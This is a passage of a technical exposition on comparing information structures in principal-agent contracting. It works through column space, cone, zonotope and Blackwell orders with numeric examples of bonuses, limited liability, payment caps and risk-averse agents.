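If the agent is risk-neutral and has no limited liability, every implementable action costs the principal the first-best amount. Subtracting the same sum from every payment in a contract that implements a0 does not change the agent's comparison between actions, so the principal can keep subtracting until the agent's expected payoff equals his outside option. His expected pay is then C(a0) plus the outside option, whichever experiment the principal uses.

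The first target above has probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and costs the technician 0.5. If he is risk neutral and his outside option is zero, the owner can use H, fine him 4.5 after a fail and pay him 5.5 after a pass. The machine passes half the time, so she pays 0.5 on average. If the pass probabilities in the three states were 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51 instead, the fine would be 49.5 and the reward 50.5, and she would still pay 0.5 on average.

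Information therefore affects only whether the cost is finite, so the column space order ranks experiments by cost as well as by implementability. Xia shows that this ranking also holds for risk-averse parties who share an attitude to risk, if cost means the principal's expected loss of utility. It fails when only the agent is risk averse, because the principal must compensate him for the larger variation in pay that a noisier measure requires.

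Limited liability on its own does not change which actions the principal can implement. With finitely many realizations, any contract has a lowest payment. If it is negative, the principal can raise the agent's utility by the same constant after every realization until no payment is below zero. The agent's incentives stay the same and he is better off, so he still accepts the job. Dütting and colleagues therefore state Hermalin and Katz's rule for contracts with non-negative payments. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) uses the same shift to compute the cheapest contract. Its algorithm first finds payments with the right incentives, ignoring limited liability, and then moves them all by a constant to satisfy the remaining constraints. A payment cap can rule out actions, because lowering every payment to fit under it may make the agent reject the job.

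Adding a constant to every payment to make a contract feasible under limited liability costs the principal money. With H, the owner has to add 4.5 to both payments, so the technician gets nothing after a fail and 10 after a pass. The owner's expected payment rises from 0.5 to 5. With the noisier version of the test, it rises to 50.

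## Limited liability and participation with a risk-neutral agent

The two versions of the owner's pass-or-fail test have the same column space, so the column space order cannot explain why the noisier one costs her ten times as much under limited liability. What matters is which state-dependent utilities she can produce without ever taking money from the technician. For a risk-neutral agent, the feasible set of an experiment E is

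```
Cone E  =  { E t :  t is any list of M non-negative payments }
```

The principal can now combine the columns of E only with non-negative weights. The resulting set is a cone, so it contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

With two states, the cone is a wedge in the plane, and its edges run along the columns with the largest and smallest ratios of x_right to x_left. The columns of E1 are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so the firm can make x_right anything from 3/7 to 7/3 times x_left. Under E2 the range is from 1/4 to 4. The blank column, (0.5, 0.5), lies inside the wedge, so it does not widen it. If the firm could see how the project turned out, it could choose any non-negative pair.

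### What the firm pays

Suppose the worker is risk neutral and his outside option is zero. To implement a = 1, the firm needs x_right to exceed x_left by at least 2. The project then always ends up on the right, so the firm's expected payment is x_right. Under E1, x_left is at least 3/7 of x_right, so the gap is at most 4/7 of x_right, and x_right must be at least 3.5. Under E2, the gap can be as much as 3/4 of x_right, so x_right only needs to be 8/3.

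| Measure | Cheapest contract | (x_left, x_right) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 5 after R | (1.5, 3.5) | 3.5 |
| E2 | 20/3 after R | (2/3, 8/3) | 2.67 |
| E3 | 20/3 after strong R | (2/3, 8/3) | 2.67 |
| State observed | 2 after right | (0, 2) | 2 |

The firm cannot produce (2/3, 8/3) with E1, because the only contract that does so pays 25/6 after R and fines the worker 5/6 after L, which limited liability rules out. With E2, the firm could reproduce E1's (1.5, 3.5) at the same cost of 3.5, but the contract would include a payment of 5/3 after the blank that has no effect on incentives. Dropping that payment lowers the firm's expected cost by 5/6, to 8/3.

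Even with a perfect measure, the firm must pay 2 to get the effort it wants, twice the first-best cost of 1. A worker who gets a bonus b when the project ends up on the right chooses an effort of b/2, so a bonus of 1 gets only half that effort. The last bit of effort costs him 2 per unit, and the firm has to pay at that rate for all of it, although the average cost is only 1. If the firm could fine him, it would pay him 1 after right and fine him 1 after left. Limited liability rules out the fine and leaves him a rent of 1. Noise raises the rent to 2.5 under E1 and 1.67 under E2.

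### Why the most telling realization gets all the pay

The likelihood ratio of a realization is how much more probable it is in one state than in another. Suppose the firm pays a bonus b after a realization that has probability p when the state is right and q when it is left, and let L = p/q. The bonus creates a gap of b(p − q) between the states and costs bp on average. The cost of a required gap g is therefore

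```
cost  =  g × p / (p − q)  =  g × L / (L − 1)
```

For R, the likelihood ratio is 7/3 under E1 and 4 under E2. The formula gives 2 × 7/4 = 3.5 for E1 and 2 × 4/3 ≈ 2.67 for E2, as in the table.

The cost per unit of gap falls as the ratio L rises, so the firm never gains by splitting the bonus between two realizations with different ratios. Under E3, paying after a weak R, which has a ratio of 1.5, costs 3 per unit of gap, while paying after a strong R costs 1.33. The firm therefore pays nothing after a weak R, and E3 is no cheaper than E2 even though it is more informative. This result would change if the worker were risk-averse.

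The formula depends on p and q only through their ratio, so for a given ratio, how often the realization occurs does not affect the cost. Suppose an audit gives no verdict 99 times in 100 and otherwise gives one that is correct 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of R is 9, and the firm needs a bonus of 250. A worker whose project ends up on the right gets the bonus with probability 0.9 per cent, so the firm pays 2.25 on average, less than with E2. If verdicts were rarer, the bonus would rise in proportion and the expected payment would stay the same.

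To get an effort a below 1, the firm pays on average x_left plus a times the gap g, which equals g × (a + 1/(L − 1)). An effort of 0.6 requires a gap of 1.2, so the firm pays 1.62 on average with E1 and 1.12 with E2. For any target effort, the realization with the highest L is again the cheapest to reward.

Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, proved a similar result for an agent who chooses effort on a scale. If extra effort raises the probability of favourable signals at a decreasing rate, the principal needs to know only whether the most favourable signal occurred.

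One of their examples is a test made up of several independent checks. The agent gets the bonus if he passes every check and nothing otherwise. If the firm could run E1 twice on each project, it would pay 5 after two Rs and nothing after one R and one L. The likelihood ratio of two Rs is 49/9, so the expected payment falls to 2.45. More than half of the workers whose projects end up on the right would get nothing.

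When the states are actions, the formula also covers a choice between working and shirking. Dütting and colleagues point out that with two actions, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which need not be the outcome the principal values most. Suppose a worker who works produces a poor result with probability 0.2, a good one with 0.6 and a brilliant one with 0.2, while a shirker's probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Working doesn't change the chance of a brilliant result. If working costs him 1, the firm pays 2.5 for a good result and nothing for a brilliant one. Dütting and colleagues count this non-monotonic pay as a shortcoming of optimal contracts, along with their sensitivity to small changes in the probabilities.

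With more than two states, the principal may need to pay after several realizations. Suppose the machine's owner gets a three-way report that names the true state 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent. To give the technician the differences of 1 and 2 that he needs, she pays 2.5 when the report is "badly" and 5 when it is "well". His state-dependent utility is then (1.5, 2.5, 3.5), and at her target of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) she pays 2.5 on average, half as much as with H. Xia notes that even when the principal pays after several realizations, those realizations must be non-redundant, meaning that no column is a combination of the others.

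### The cone order

An experiment E ranks above E' in the cone order if Cone E contains Cone E'. Xia proves that E ranks above E' if and only if, in every problem with a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, E implements every action at no higher cost than E' does.

Sufficiency follows from the earlier argument about larger feasible sets, because a risk-neutral agent's expected pay depends only on x.

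For necessity, suppose that some x lies in Cone E' but not in Cone E. Xia again constructs a flexible job whose marginal costs at the target m0 equal x. Giving the agent x + k(1, ..., 1) costs the principal m0 · x + k, so she wants the smallest k that non-negative payments allow. With E' she can set k = 0 and pay m0 · x, or perhaps less. With E, any feasible k is positive, because if k were zero or negative, she could add −k to every payment, keeping them all non-negative, and produce x, which lies outside Cone E. With E she therefore pays more than m0 · x, or cannot implement m0 at all.

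Xia shows that the same order ranks experiments by profit. If some action costs more to implement with E than with another experiment, a principal who values that action highly and all others at zero earns less with E.

The order also has a matrix form: E' = EG for some G with no negative entries. As in the column space order, G converts a contract under E' into one under E, and its non-negative entries now ensure that no payment turns negative. The recipe in the previous section for converting contracts from E1 to E2 had negative weights, and so could call for fines. But E2 has three realizations and only two states to serve, so other recipes exist, and one of them has no negative weights:

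| Realization of E2 | Payment |
|---|---|
| L | 4/3 of t_L |
| N | 1/3 of t_L plus 1/3 of t_R |
| R | 4/3 of t_R |

Here t_L and t_R are the payments under E1. The weights in the three rows sum to 4/3, 2/3 and 4/3 rather than 1, so they do not form a garbling. No non-negative weights work in the other direction, since (2/3, 8/3) requires a negative payment under E1. E2 therefore ranks strictly above E1 in the cone order, although the Blackwell order does not rank them. Every garbling matrix has non-negative entries, so the cone order agrees with the Blackwell order whenever the Blackwell order ranks two experiments.

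In terms of beliefs, E ranks above E' if and only if the convex hull of its posteriors contains that of the posteriors from E'. The convex hull is the set of weighted averages of the posteriors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Unlike the affine hull, it excludes points beyond the posteriors. If left and right are equally likely beforehand, E1 moves the probability of right to 0.3 or 0.7, and E2 moves it to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The interval from 0.2 to 0.8 contains the one from 0.3 to 0.7, so E2 ranks above E1. As with the column space order, Xia shows that it is enough to check one prior that gives every state positive probability.

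The cone order appeared earlier in research on privacy. Chatzikokolakis, Fernandes and Palamidessi (2020), in *Refinement Orders for Quantitative Information Flow and Differential Privacy*, treat a matrix like E as a system whose output leaks information about a secret. They judge each system by its most revealing output, however rare, because an individual may want to limit the damage from any possible breach, whereas an insurer cares about the average. They allow any measure of exposure for which averaging two beliefs never gives one more exposed than the worse of the two. By every such measure, one system leaks at least as much as another exactly when the convex hull of its posteriors contains the other's. Rarity is also irrelevant in the contracting problem, but there the reason is that a principal can always compensate for it with a larger bonus.

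The cone order leaves some pairs unranked even with two states. For example, it does not rank E2 against a measure that shows R with probability 0.45 if the state is right and 0.05 if it is left, and is otherwise blank. R has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the firm can implement a = 1 for 2.25 with this measure, less than with E2. But a blank is only 1.73 times as likely if the state is left as if it is right. If the firm wanted the project to end up on the left and the worker's costs were mirrored, the firm would pay 4.75 with this measure and 2.67 with E2.

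No such conflict arises for a single target action. Demougin and Fluet show that one number then summarizes each signal system: the proportional rate at which a little more effort raises the probability of the bonus. Their ranking is therefore complete for any given action, but only partial across actions, because in their model the signals depend directly on effort and the most informative signal can change with the target. In one of their examples, the principal should reward one signal when the target effort is below a threshold and another when it is above.

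### When the participation constraint binds

If the outside option is zero, limited liability makes participation automatic. The agent has a free action and never receives a negative payment, so, as Dütting and colleagues note, he can always get at least zero.

With a better outside option, the principal has two lower bounds on what she pays. Let K be the cost of the cheapest contract that satisfies the incentive constraint and limited liability. No contract that also satisfies participation can cost less than K, and none can cost less than C(a0) plus the outside option, since a risk-neutral agent accepts nothing less. The principal can always attain the larger of the two. If K already gives the agent enough, she uses that contract unchanged. If not, she adds the shortfall to every payment, which keeps the payments non-negative and does not affect his choice of action. Hence

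```
cost of a0  =  max { K ,  C(a0) + outside option }
```

In the firm's example C(a0) = 1, and the costs are as follows:

| Outside option | E1 | E2 | State observed | First-best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With an outside option of 2, the worker's rent under E1 is still positive, so the firm pays the same as before. Under E2 the firm must add 1/3 to each payment, and it then pays no more than it would if it could see the state. With an outside option of 3, the participation constraint binds under both measures, and the firm has no reason to prefer E2. The difference disappears once the outside option reaches 2.5, the worker's payoff from E1's cheapest contract net of effort cost. The less accurate the measure, the higher the outside option must be before noise stops raising the firm's expected payment. For a measure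 that is right 51 per cent of the time, K is 51, so the outside option must reach 50.

Xia leaves the outside option out of the comparison, arguing that the principal can solve the problem as if it were zero and then add it as a lump sum. Under limited liability, this overpays an agent who already earns a rent. With an outside option of 2, the firm would pay 5.5 with E1, although 3.5 is enough. The ranking of experiments still holds, because replacing K with the larger of K and a number common to all experiments cannot reverse their order. But one experiment's advantage over another does change in size, and may fall to zero.

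Allowing limited fines has a similar effect. In Demougin and Fluet's model, the principal can fine the agent up to f, and the agent's outside option is zero. She can lower every payment in the cheapest contract by up to f, so her cost is the larger of K − f and C(a0). If the firm can fine the worker up to 1, it pays 2.5 with E1 and 1.67 with E2. With fines of up to 2.5, the firm's cost is first-best with either measure.

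### A cap without a floor

Suppose instead that the principal can fine the agent without limit but cannot pay more than B after any realization. A contract is then a payment of B minus a non-negative deduction for each realization. Since the rows of E sum to one, the feasible set is B(1, ..., 1) minus Cone E. One experiment's feasible set therefore contains another's exactly when its cone contains the other's, and Xia shows that the cone order again characterizes the cost comparison.

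Here the measures differ in how high the cap on pay must be. Because there is no floor, every action the firm can implement again costs the first-best amount. Suppose the outside option is zero and the firm wants to implement a = 1. With E1, it pays the worker 2.5 after R and fines him 2.5 after L, so the cap must be at least 2.5. With E2, a cap of 5/3 is enough, because the firm can pay 5/3 after both R and the blank and fine him 5 after L, which happens only one time in ten. With any cap from 5/3 up to but not including 2.5, the firm can implement a = 1 at a cost of 1 with E2 but cannot implement it with E1.

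## Payments bounded on both sides, and how this compares with Blackwell's order

A firm that can neither fine its workers nor pay unlimited bonuses faces a floor and a cap at the same time. If the agent is risk neutral and every payment must lie between 0 and B, the state-dependent utilities that the principal can produce with an experiment E are B times the set

```
Zon E  =  { E v :  every entry of v lies between 0 and 1 }
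```

This set is the zonotope of E. An experiment ranks above another in the zonotope order if its zonotope contains the other's. The size of the cap, B, does not affect the ranking because it scales both sets by the same factor.

Xia traces the order to Blackwell's 1953 paper, which used it without naming it. The name comes from Bertschinger and Rauh's *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014). Chen calls the set a Lorenz zonoid, after the curve economists use to measure inequality.

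### The shape of the set

With two states a zonotope is a convex polygon, and with three it is usually a convex solid. Its corners come from contracts that pay either the full cap or nothing after each realization, so every corner is a sum of some of the columns of E. Paying nothing gives the origin, and paying the full cap after every realization gives (1, ..., 1), because every row of E sums to one. The zonotope also contains the diagonal between these two points, since the principal can pay the same amount after every realization.

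The set is symmetric about its centre, (½, ..., ½). If the payments v produce x, then paying the cap minus each original payment, 1 − v, produces 1 − x. A useless experiment produces only the diagonal, while one that reveals the state produces the whole square or cube.

For the firm's project, write each point as (x_left, x_right). Starting from (0, 0) and adding the columns in order, from the one that most favours right to the one that least does, traces the upper boundary of the zonotope:

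| Measure | Corners between (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the upper boundary | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | (0.3, 0.7) | parallelogram |
| E2 | (0.1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.9) | hexagon |
| E3 | (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7), (0.6, 0.9) | octagon |

The lower boundary has the same corners with the coordinates swapped. Neither of the zonotopes of E1 and E2 contains the other. At x_left = 0.3, E1 reaches x_right = 0.7 but E2 reaches only 0.6. At x_left = 0.1, E2 reaches 0.4 but E1 reaches only 0.23.

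The zonotope of E3 contains those of E1 and E2, and its corners are exactly their corners combined. Bertschinger and Rauh show that with two states, the smallest convex set containing two zonotopes is always the zonotope of some experiment. For E1 and E2 that experiment is E3, so any measure that ranks above both E1 and E2 also ranks above E3. With three or more states, two experiments need not have such a least upper bound, which is the result their title refers to.

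### What a cap does to the firm's costs

The action a = 1 requires a gap of 2 between x_right and x_left. To create it, the firm has to pay at least 5 after R under E1 and at least 20/3 under E2, so the cap must be at least that high. Under E3, each unit paid after a strong R adds 0.3 to the gap and each unit paid after a weak R adds 0.1, so a cap of 5 is enough if the firm pays 5 after both.

Suppose the cap is 6 and the worker's outside option is zero. With E1, the firm pays 5 after R as before, at an expected cost of 3.5. With E2, the largest gap it can create is 1.8, which is less than the required 2, so it cannot implement a = 1. With E3, it pays 6 after a strong R, which produces a gap of 1.8, and gets the remaining 0.2 by paying 2 after a weak R. The expected cost is 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.

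| Cap | E1 | E2 | E3 | State observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | impossible | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | impossible | 3 | 2 |
| 20/3 or more | 3.5 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2 |

E2 ranks above E1 in the cone order, yet a firm that can pay at most 6 needs E1. With a cap, the firm can't make up for rare evidence with a bigger bonus, so it also matters how often good evidence turns up. The audit from the previous section, which gives a verdict one time in a hundred, costs the firm 2.25 on average, but only if the firm can make a single payment of 250.

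The weak verdicts of E3 were useless to the firm when it could pay any bonus, but under a cap they become useful once the bonus for a strong R reaches the cap. When the cap is between 5 and 20/3, for each extra unit the firm may pay after a strong R, it can cut the payment after a weak R by three units, which lowers its expected cost by 0.5.

### Which actions a bounded contract can implement

Limited liability alone rules out no actions, but adding a cap can. At a cap of 6, E1 implements a = 1 and E2 does not. In other cases, E2 does better. If the cap is 20/3 and the worker's outside option is 4.5, he needs an expected wage of at least 5.5 to take the job and choose a = 1. With E2, the firm can pay 20/3 after R, 17/3 after a blank and nothing otherwise, for an expected wage of exactly 5.5. With E1, the payment after R must exceed the payment after L by 5, so the firm can pay at most 20/3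 after R and 5/3 after L. The expected wage is then about 5.17, and the worker turns the job down.

Chen proves that only inclusion of the zonotopes rules out such reversals. If payments must lie between two bounds, E can implement every action that E' can, in every agency problem, if and only if the zonotope of E contains that of E'. The agent's attitude to risk does not affect this result, because bounds on payments also bound his utility from pay, and pay affects his decisions only through utility. Chen also shows that the same inclusion is necessary and sufficient for E never to cost more than E', including when the agent is risk-averse.

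Proving that inclusion is necessary takes more care than it did for cones. Suppose payments are measured in units of the cap and some x lies in Zon E' but not in Zon E. As before, let the job be flexible, with marginal costs at the target equal to x. With E, the principal needs some k for which x + k(1, ..., 1) lies in Zon E. Since Zon E is convex and does not contain x, the values of k that work form an interval that excludes zero.

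If no value of k works, E cannot implement the target. If all the values are positive, E costs more than E'. If they are all negative, E may well be cheaper, since it leaves the agent with less. Xia handles this case by using the symmetry of the zonotope to replace the job with one whose marginal costs are 1 − x. This vector also lies in Zon E' and outside Zon E, and the replacement reverses the sign of every k, so E now costs more than E'.

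Chen's proof for implementability uses the reverse construction. It takes a job in which every payoff the agent can get under E is below x, and sets his outside option so that x is just enough for him to accept. The principal can then hire him with E' but not with E. The firm's problem with an outside option of 4.5 is an example.

### Checking the order

A convex set contains a zonotope if it contains all its corners. E therefore ranks above E' exactly when Zon E contains the sum of every subset of the columns of E'. If E' has four realizations, there are 16 such sums, counting the empty one. Two are the ends of the diagonal, which Zon E always contains. The other 14 form seven mirror pairs, and because Zon E is symmetric, it is enough to check one sum from each pair.

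Checking the columns one at a time is not enough, as E2 and E3 illustrate. Each column of E3 lies in the zonotope of E2:

```
strong L  =  L                        (0.4, 0.1)
weak L    =  1/3 of L  +  1/3 of N    (0.3, 0.2)
weak R    =  1/3 of N  +  1/3 of R    (0.2, 0.3)
strong R  =  R                        (0.1, 0.4)
```

If a firm with E3 pays the cap after just one of these realizations, a firm with E2 can produce the same state-dependent utility without exceeding the cap. But if the firm with E3 pays the cap after both a strong and a weak R, it produces (0.3, 0.7). Adding the last two recipes then gives a payment after R of 4/3 of the cap, which isn't allowed. No other recipe works, since (0.3, 0.7) lies outside the zonotope of E2. The sums have to be checked because a contract can pay after several realizations, and the payments needed to copy them can add up to more than the cap after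 a single realization of E2.

The order can also be stated in terms of beliefs. If each state is given a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for left, then each posterior implies an expected score. The posteriors from E dominate those from E' in the linear convex order if, for every choice of scores, the expected score under E is a mean-preserving spread of the expected score under E', meaning that it has the same average but is more dispersed. Blackwell's order corresponds to the stricter convex order, which requires E to give at least as high an average for every convex function of the whole list of posterior probabilities, not only for convex functions of a single expected score.

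To see why the zonotope order is equivalent to the linear convex order, pick any direction b and ask how far the zonotope extends that way. The v that takes the principal furthest pays in full after every realization m whose column E_m has b · E_m above zero, and nothing after the others. The distance, up to the length of b, is therefore

```
max(0, b · E_1)  +  max(0, b · E_2)  +  ...  +  max(0, b · E_M)
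```

Fix a prior that gives every state positive probability, and let the score of state n be b_n divided by its prior probability. Then b · E_m is the probability of realization m times the expected score after it. The sum of max(0, b · E_m) over m, which is how far Zon E extends in direction b, is therefore the average of max(0, expected score). One convex set contains another exactly when it extends at least as far in every direction. Since b is arbitrary, we can subtract any threshold from all the scores. So Zon E contains Zon E' exactly when, for every choice of scores and every threshold, the average of max(0, expected score − threshold) is at least as large under E as under E'. The expected score has the same mean under both experiments, so this is the standard test for whether its distribution under E is a mean-preserving spread of its distribution under E'.

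For E1 and E2, suppose left and right are equally likely and have scores 0 and 1. The expected score is then the posterior probability of right. The average excess of this probability over 0.5, counting lower values as zero, is 0.1 under E1 and 0.075 under E2. Over 0.75, it is 0 under E1 and 0.0125 under E2. Neither distribution is therefore a spread of the other, and the order does not rank the two experiments.

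These two thresholds correspond to the two decisions described at the start, guessing the state and accepting a bet that is worth taking only if she is more than 75 per cent sure. A decision maker with two options chooses the first with some probability after each realization. If v lists these probabilities, then Ev lists the probability that she chooses the first option in each state. The zonotope therefore contains every such list she can achieve. Bertschinger and Rauh prove that E ranks above E' in the zonotope order if and only if E is at least as valuable in every decision problem with two options.

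Chen argues that the linear convex order is much easier to check than Blackwell's because it involves only convex functions of one variable. This is an advantage when there are infinitely many realizations. When there are finitely many, a computer can quickly check for a garbling by solving a linear program, while the number of column sums doubles with each extra realization.

### Two states and three

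With two states, the zonotope order is the same as Blackwell's. The probability of one state determines the whole posterior, so a convex function of the posterior is a convex function of one score. The necessary part of Blackwell's theorem, which Holmstrom left open in 1982, therefore also holds for agency problems with two states and bounded payments.

With three or more states, garbling still implies zonotope inclusion, but the converse fails. Bertschinger and Rauh give a three-state example, which fits the technician's machine. Call the states off, badly and well, and consider two inspections:

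```
            off  badly  well  blank              not well  not badly  not off
off       | 0.5   0     0     0.5 |            |   0.5       0.5        0    |
badly P = | 0     0.5   0     0.5 |        Q = |   0.5       0          0.5  |
well      | 0     0     0.5   0.5 |            |   0         0.5        0.5  |
```

Experiment P reveals the state with probability one half and otherwise gives no information. Experiment Q always rules out one of the two false states, each with equal probability.

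Q is not a garbling of P. To imitate Q, someone who sees a blank from P would have to report one of Q's three results. But a blank can occur in every state, and each of Q's results is impossible in one state, so any result they reported would sometimes be impossible in the true state.

P nevertheless ranks above Q in the zonotope order, because every corner of Zon Q lies in Zon P. The first column of Q, (0.5, 0.5, 0), is the sum of the "off" and "badly" columns of P. The first two columns of Q add up to (1, 0.5, 0.5), which is the sum of the "off" and "blank" columns of P. The other columns of Q and the sums of its other pairs are also sums of columns of P. All three columns of Q add up to (1, 1, 1), as do the columns of P.

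One can also convert any contract under Q directly into one under P. After a blank, the new contract pays the middle of Q's three payments. After a report that names the state, it pays the sum of the two payments that Q could have led to in that state, minus the middle payment. This amount is the low payment, the high payment, or low + high − middle, which lies between them, so the new contract respects any floor and cap that the old one did.

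Suppose the technician needs utility differences of 1 and 2, as before, and the owner wants probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Under Q, the cheapest contract pays 0 after "not well", 2 after "not badly" and 4 after "not off". This gives the technician expected payoffs of (1, 2, 3) at an expected cost of 2. The conversion for P pays 0, 2 and 4 after "off", "badly" and "well", and 2 after a blank, which gives the same expected payoffs. The owner can then drop the payment after a blank, since it has no effect on incentives, which lowers her expected cost to 1. A payment cap of 4 is enough under both P and Q.

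The payment after a blank depends on which of Q's payments is in the middle, so the conversion changes with the contract. A garbling would provide a single conversion for all contracts. Conversely, if a single matrix G converts every contract, the payments in v = Gv' must stay between 0 and 1 whenever the payments in v' do, so G has no negative entries and no row that sums to more than one. For P to reproduce a flat wage, each row must sum to exactly one, which makes G a garbling. Blackwell's order therefore requires one conversion that works for every contract, while the zonotope order lets the conversion depend on the contract.

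Chen extends the example to any number of states N. The first experiment gives a blank result with probability ε and otherwise reveals the state. The second rules out one false state, chosen at random. The first ranks above the second in the zonotope order whenever ε is at most (N − 2)/(N − 1), but in the Blackwell order only when ε is zero. With ten states, for example, the first experiment ranks above the second in the zonotope order even if it is blank 88 per cent of the time.

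The bound on ε follows from one contract. Suppose the principal pays the cap after every result of the second experiment except the one that rules out state 1. The agent then gets the full cap for certain in state 1 and, on average, a fraction (N − 2)/(N − 1) of it in every other state. With the first experiment, the principal can match the certain payment in state 1 only by paying the full cap after a blank, so the agent gets on average at least a fraction ε of the cap in every state. Matching the payments in the other states therefore requires ε ≤ (N − 2)/(N − 1).

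### One number per realization

P ranks above Q in every problem where the principal chooses payments, but a decision maker may still prefer Q. Suppose the machine's three states are equally likely, and she has to name one of them and loses 1 if she names the true one. With Q she never loses, because she can name the state it rules out. With P she can avoid the loss when the report reveals the state, but she has to guess after a blank, so her expected loss with P is 1/6.

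If she can only name "badly" or "well", P is as good as Q. With Q she has to guess whenever the result is "not off", which happens a third of the time, and she loses half of those guesses. Her average loss is 1/6 with either inspection. Q is better only when she has the third option.

To match Q's choices using P, she would have to name "well" after every "off" or "badly" report, and "badly" after every "off" or "well" report. She can follow either rule alone, but not both, because she would have to name both after an "off" report. After a blank, she would have to name nothing. A decision maker with many options sets several probabilities for each realization, and these must add up to one. This constraint does not arise for a principal, who sets a single payment for each realization. According to Xia, this is why Blackwell's order is stricter than moral hazard problems require.

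Each additional option can make the comparison stricter. Bertschinger and Rauh describe a sequence of orders that Blackwell defined, one for problems with at most two options (the zonotope order), one for at most three, and so on. According to an unpublished paper by Stein that Blackwell cited, these orders generally differ from one another up to the one that allows as many options as there are states. When the number of options reaches the number of realizations of the lower-ranked experiment, the comparison is the same as Blackwell's order.

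Some problems with many options still follow the zonotope order. Chen shows this for ordered options if the expected payoff has a single peak under every belief. For example, an owner choosing how many spare parts to stock can consider adding one part at a time and stop at the first one not worth adding. Her problem then splits into a series of two-option problems, and an experiment that is better in each is better overall. The naming problem does not split in this way because, however the three states are ordered, some belief makes naming the middle one the worst choice.

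The posteriors from P and Q lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. P leads to each corner with probability 1/6 and to the centre with probability 1/2, while Q leads to the midpoint of each side with probability 1/3. Pinelis (2025), in *Does the Convex Order Between the Distributions of Linear Functionals Imply the Convex Order ...?*, uses the same configuration to show that the answer to the title's question is no in two or more dimensions. By Popoviciu's inequality, the posteriors from P are at least as spread out as those from Q when projected onto any line. But some convex functions on the plane, including the payoff from the naming problem, have a higher average under Q.

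Blackwell's order can be described either by value in decision problems or by added information. Yang and Yang (2026) prove in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that, under Bayes' rule, no order strictly weaker than Blackwell's has both descriptions. This is why the zonotope order has no comparable description in terms of added information.

Suppose the class of payoffs used to compare experiments must be closed under taking the maximum. If the class contains two decision problems, it must then also contain the problem of seeing the signal and choosing which of the two to face. Choosing between two problems with two options each gives a problem with up to four options, and repeating this step produces every decision problem. A comparison that starts from two-option problems and satisfies this condition is therefore the same as Blackwell's.

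### How the four orders fit together

Raising the cap stretches the zonotope, and as the cap grows without limit the stretched sets fill out the cone. Allowing fines as well shifts the cone down the diagonal, and with unlimited fines it fills out the column space. Inclusion of the zonotopes therefore implies inclusion of the cones, which implies inclusion of the column spaces. Since garbling implies inclusion of the zonotopes, the orders are nested, from the most demanding to the least:

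| Order | Permitted payments | Condition for E to rank above E' | Posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | (every decision problem) | E' = EG, with G a garbling | convex order |
| Zonotope | between a floor and a cap | every sum of columns of E' lies in Zon E | linear convex order |
| Cone | a floor or a cap, not both | E' = EG, with no negative entries in G | convex hulls nested |
| Column space | unrestricted | E' = EG, for any G | affine hulls nested |

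The examples show that each order differs from the next. E1, E2 and E3 have the same column space, but E1 has a smaller cone than the other two. E2 and E3 have the same cone, but E3 has a larger zonotope. P ranks above Q in the zonotope order but not in Blackwell's.

Two experiments can have the same cone even if one is much more informative than the other, but Bertschinger and Rauh prove that two experiments with the same zonotope are garblings of each other. The edges of a zonotope are the columns of the experiment, after merging any that are proportional to each other, so one can recover the experiment from the zonotope. E3's octagon, for example, has one pair of parallel edges for each of its four realizations.

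The cone, zonotope and Blackwell orders coincide when the higher-ranked experiment has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. Suppose that E ranks above E' in the cone order, so E' = EG for some G without negative entries. Each row of E and E' sums to one, so a flat wage of 1 under E' corresponds to payments G(1, ..., 1) under E that give the agent an expected payment of 1 in every state. If the columns of E are linearly independent, only the flat wage of 1 does this. The rows of G must then sum to one, so G is a garbling.

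E1 has full column rank, so it ranks above only its own garblings in each of these three orders. E2 lacks full column rank because its blank column is the sum of the other two. This is why the firm could copy contracts based on E1 without fines. P's blank column is likewise the sum of its other three.

Xia also states that the zonotope and Blackwell orders coincide when the higher-ranked experiment has full row rank. P is a counterexample, since its three rows are independent and it ranks above Q only in the zonotope order. The condition in the supplement to Chen's paper is instead that no column is a combination of the others with weights that sum to one. P also meets that condition, because the weights that produce its blank column sum to three. The condition is correct when applied to the posteriors instead of the columns. Each posterior sums to one, so if one posterior is a linear combination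 of the others, the weights must also sum to one. P fails this version because its uninformative posterior is the average of its other three.

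## Risk-averse agents: when the same promise can cost different amounts

When the agent is risk averse, delivering the same x with a different experiment can cost the principal more. This happened when the firm copied x = (1.5, 3.5) from E1 to E2 for the worker with square-root utility. But the firm has no reason to copy x exactly, so a fair comparison uses the cheapest contract under each experiment.

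### The firm's project with a risk-averse worker

Suppose the worker's utility is √t, his outside option is zero and the firm cannot fine him. To implement a = 1, the firm still needs x_right to exceed x_left by 2. If a realization has probability p when the state is right and a likelihood ratio of L in favour of right, giving the worker utility v after it raises x_right − x_left by p(1 − 1/L)v and costs the firm pv² on average.

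With a risk-neutral worker, the cost rose in proportion to v, so the firm put the whole bonus on the realization with the highest L. Here the cost rises with the square of v, which makes several moderate bonuses cheaper than one large one. The firm rewards every realization with L above one and sets the utilities in proportion to 1 − 1/L, so that the last bit of gap costs the same wherever it comes from. The cost of a gap g is then

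```
cost  =  g² / S ,    where  S  =  sum of p (1 − 1/L)²  over the realizations with L > 1
```

| Measure | Payments | S | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 25 after R | 0.229 | 17.5 |
| E2 | 400/9 ≈ 44.4 after R | 0.225 | 17.8 |
| E3 | 33.7 after strong R, 6.7 after weak R | 0.258 | 15.5 |

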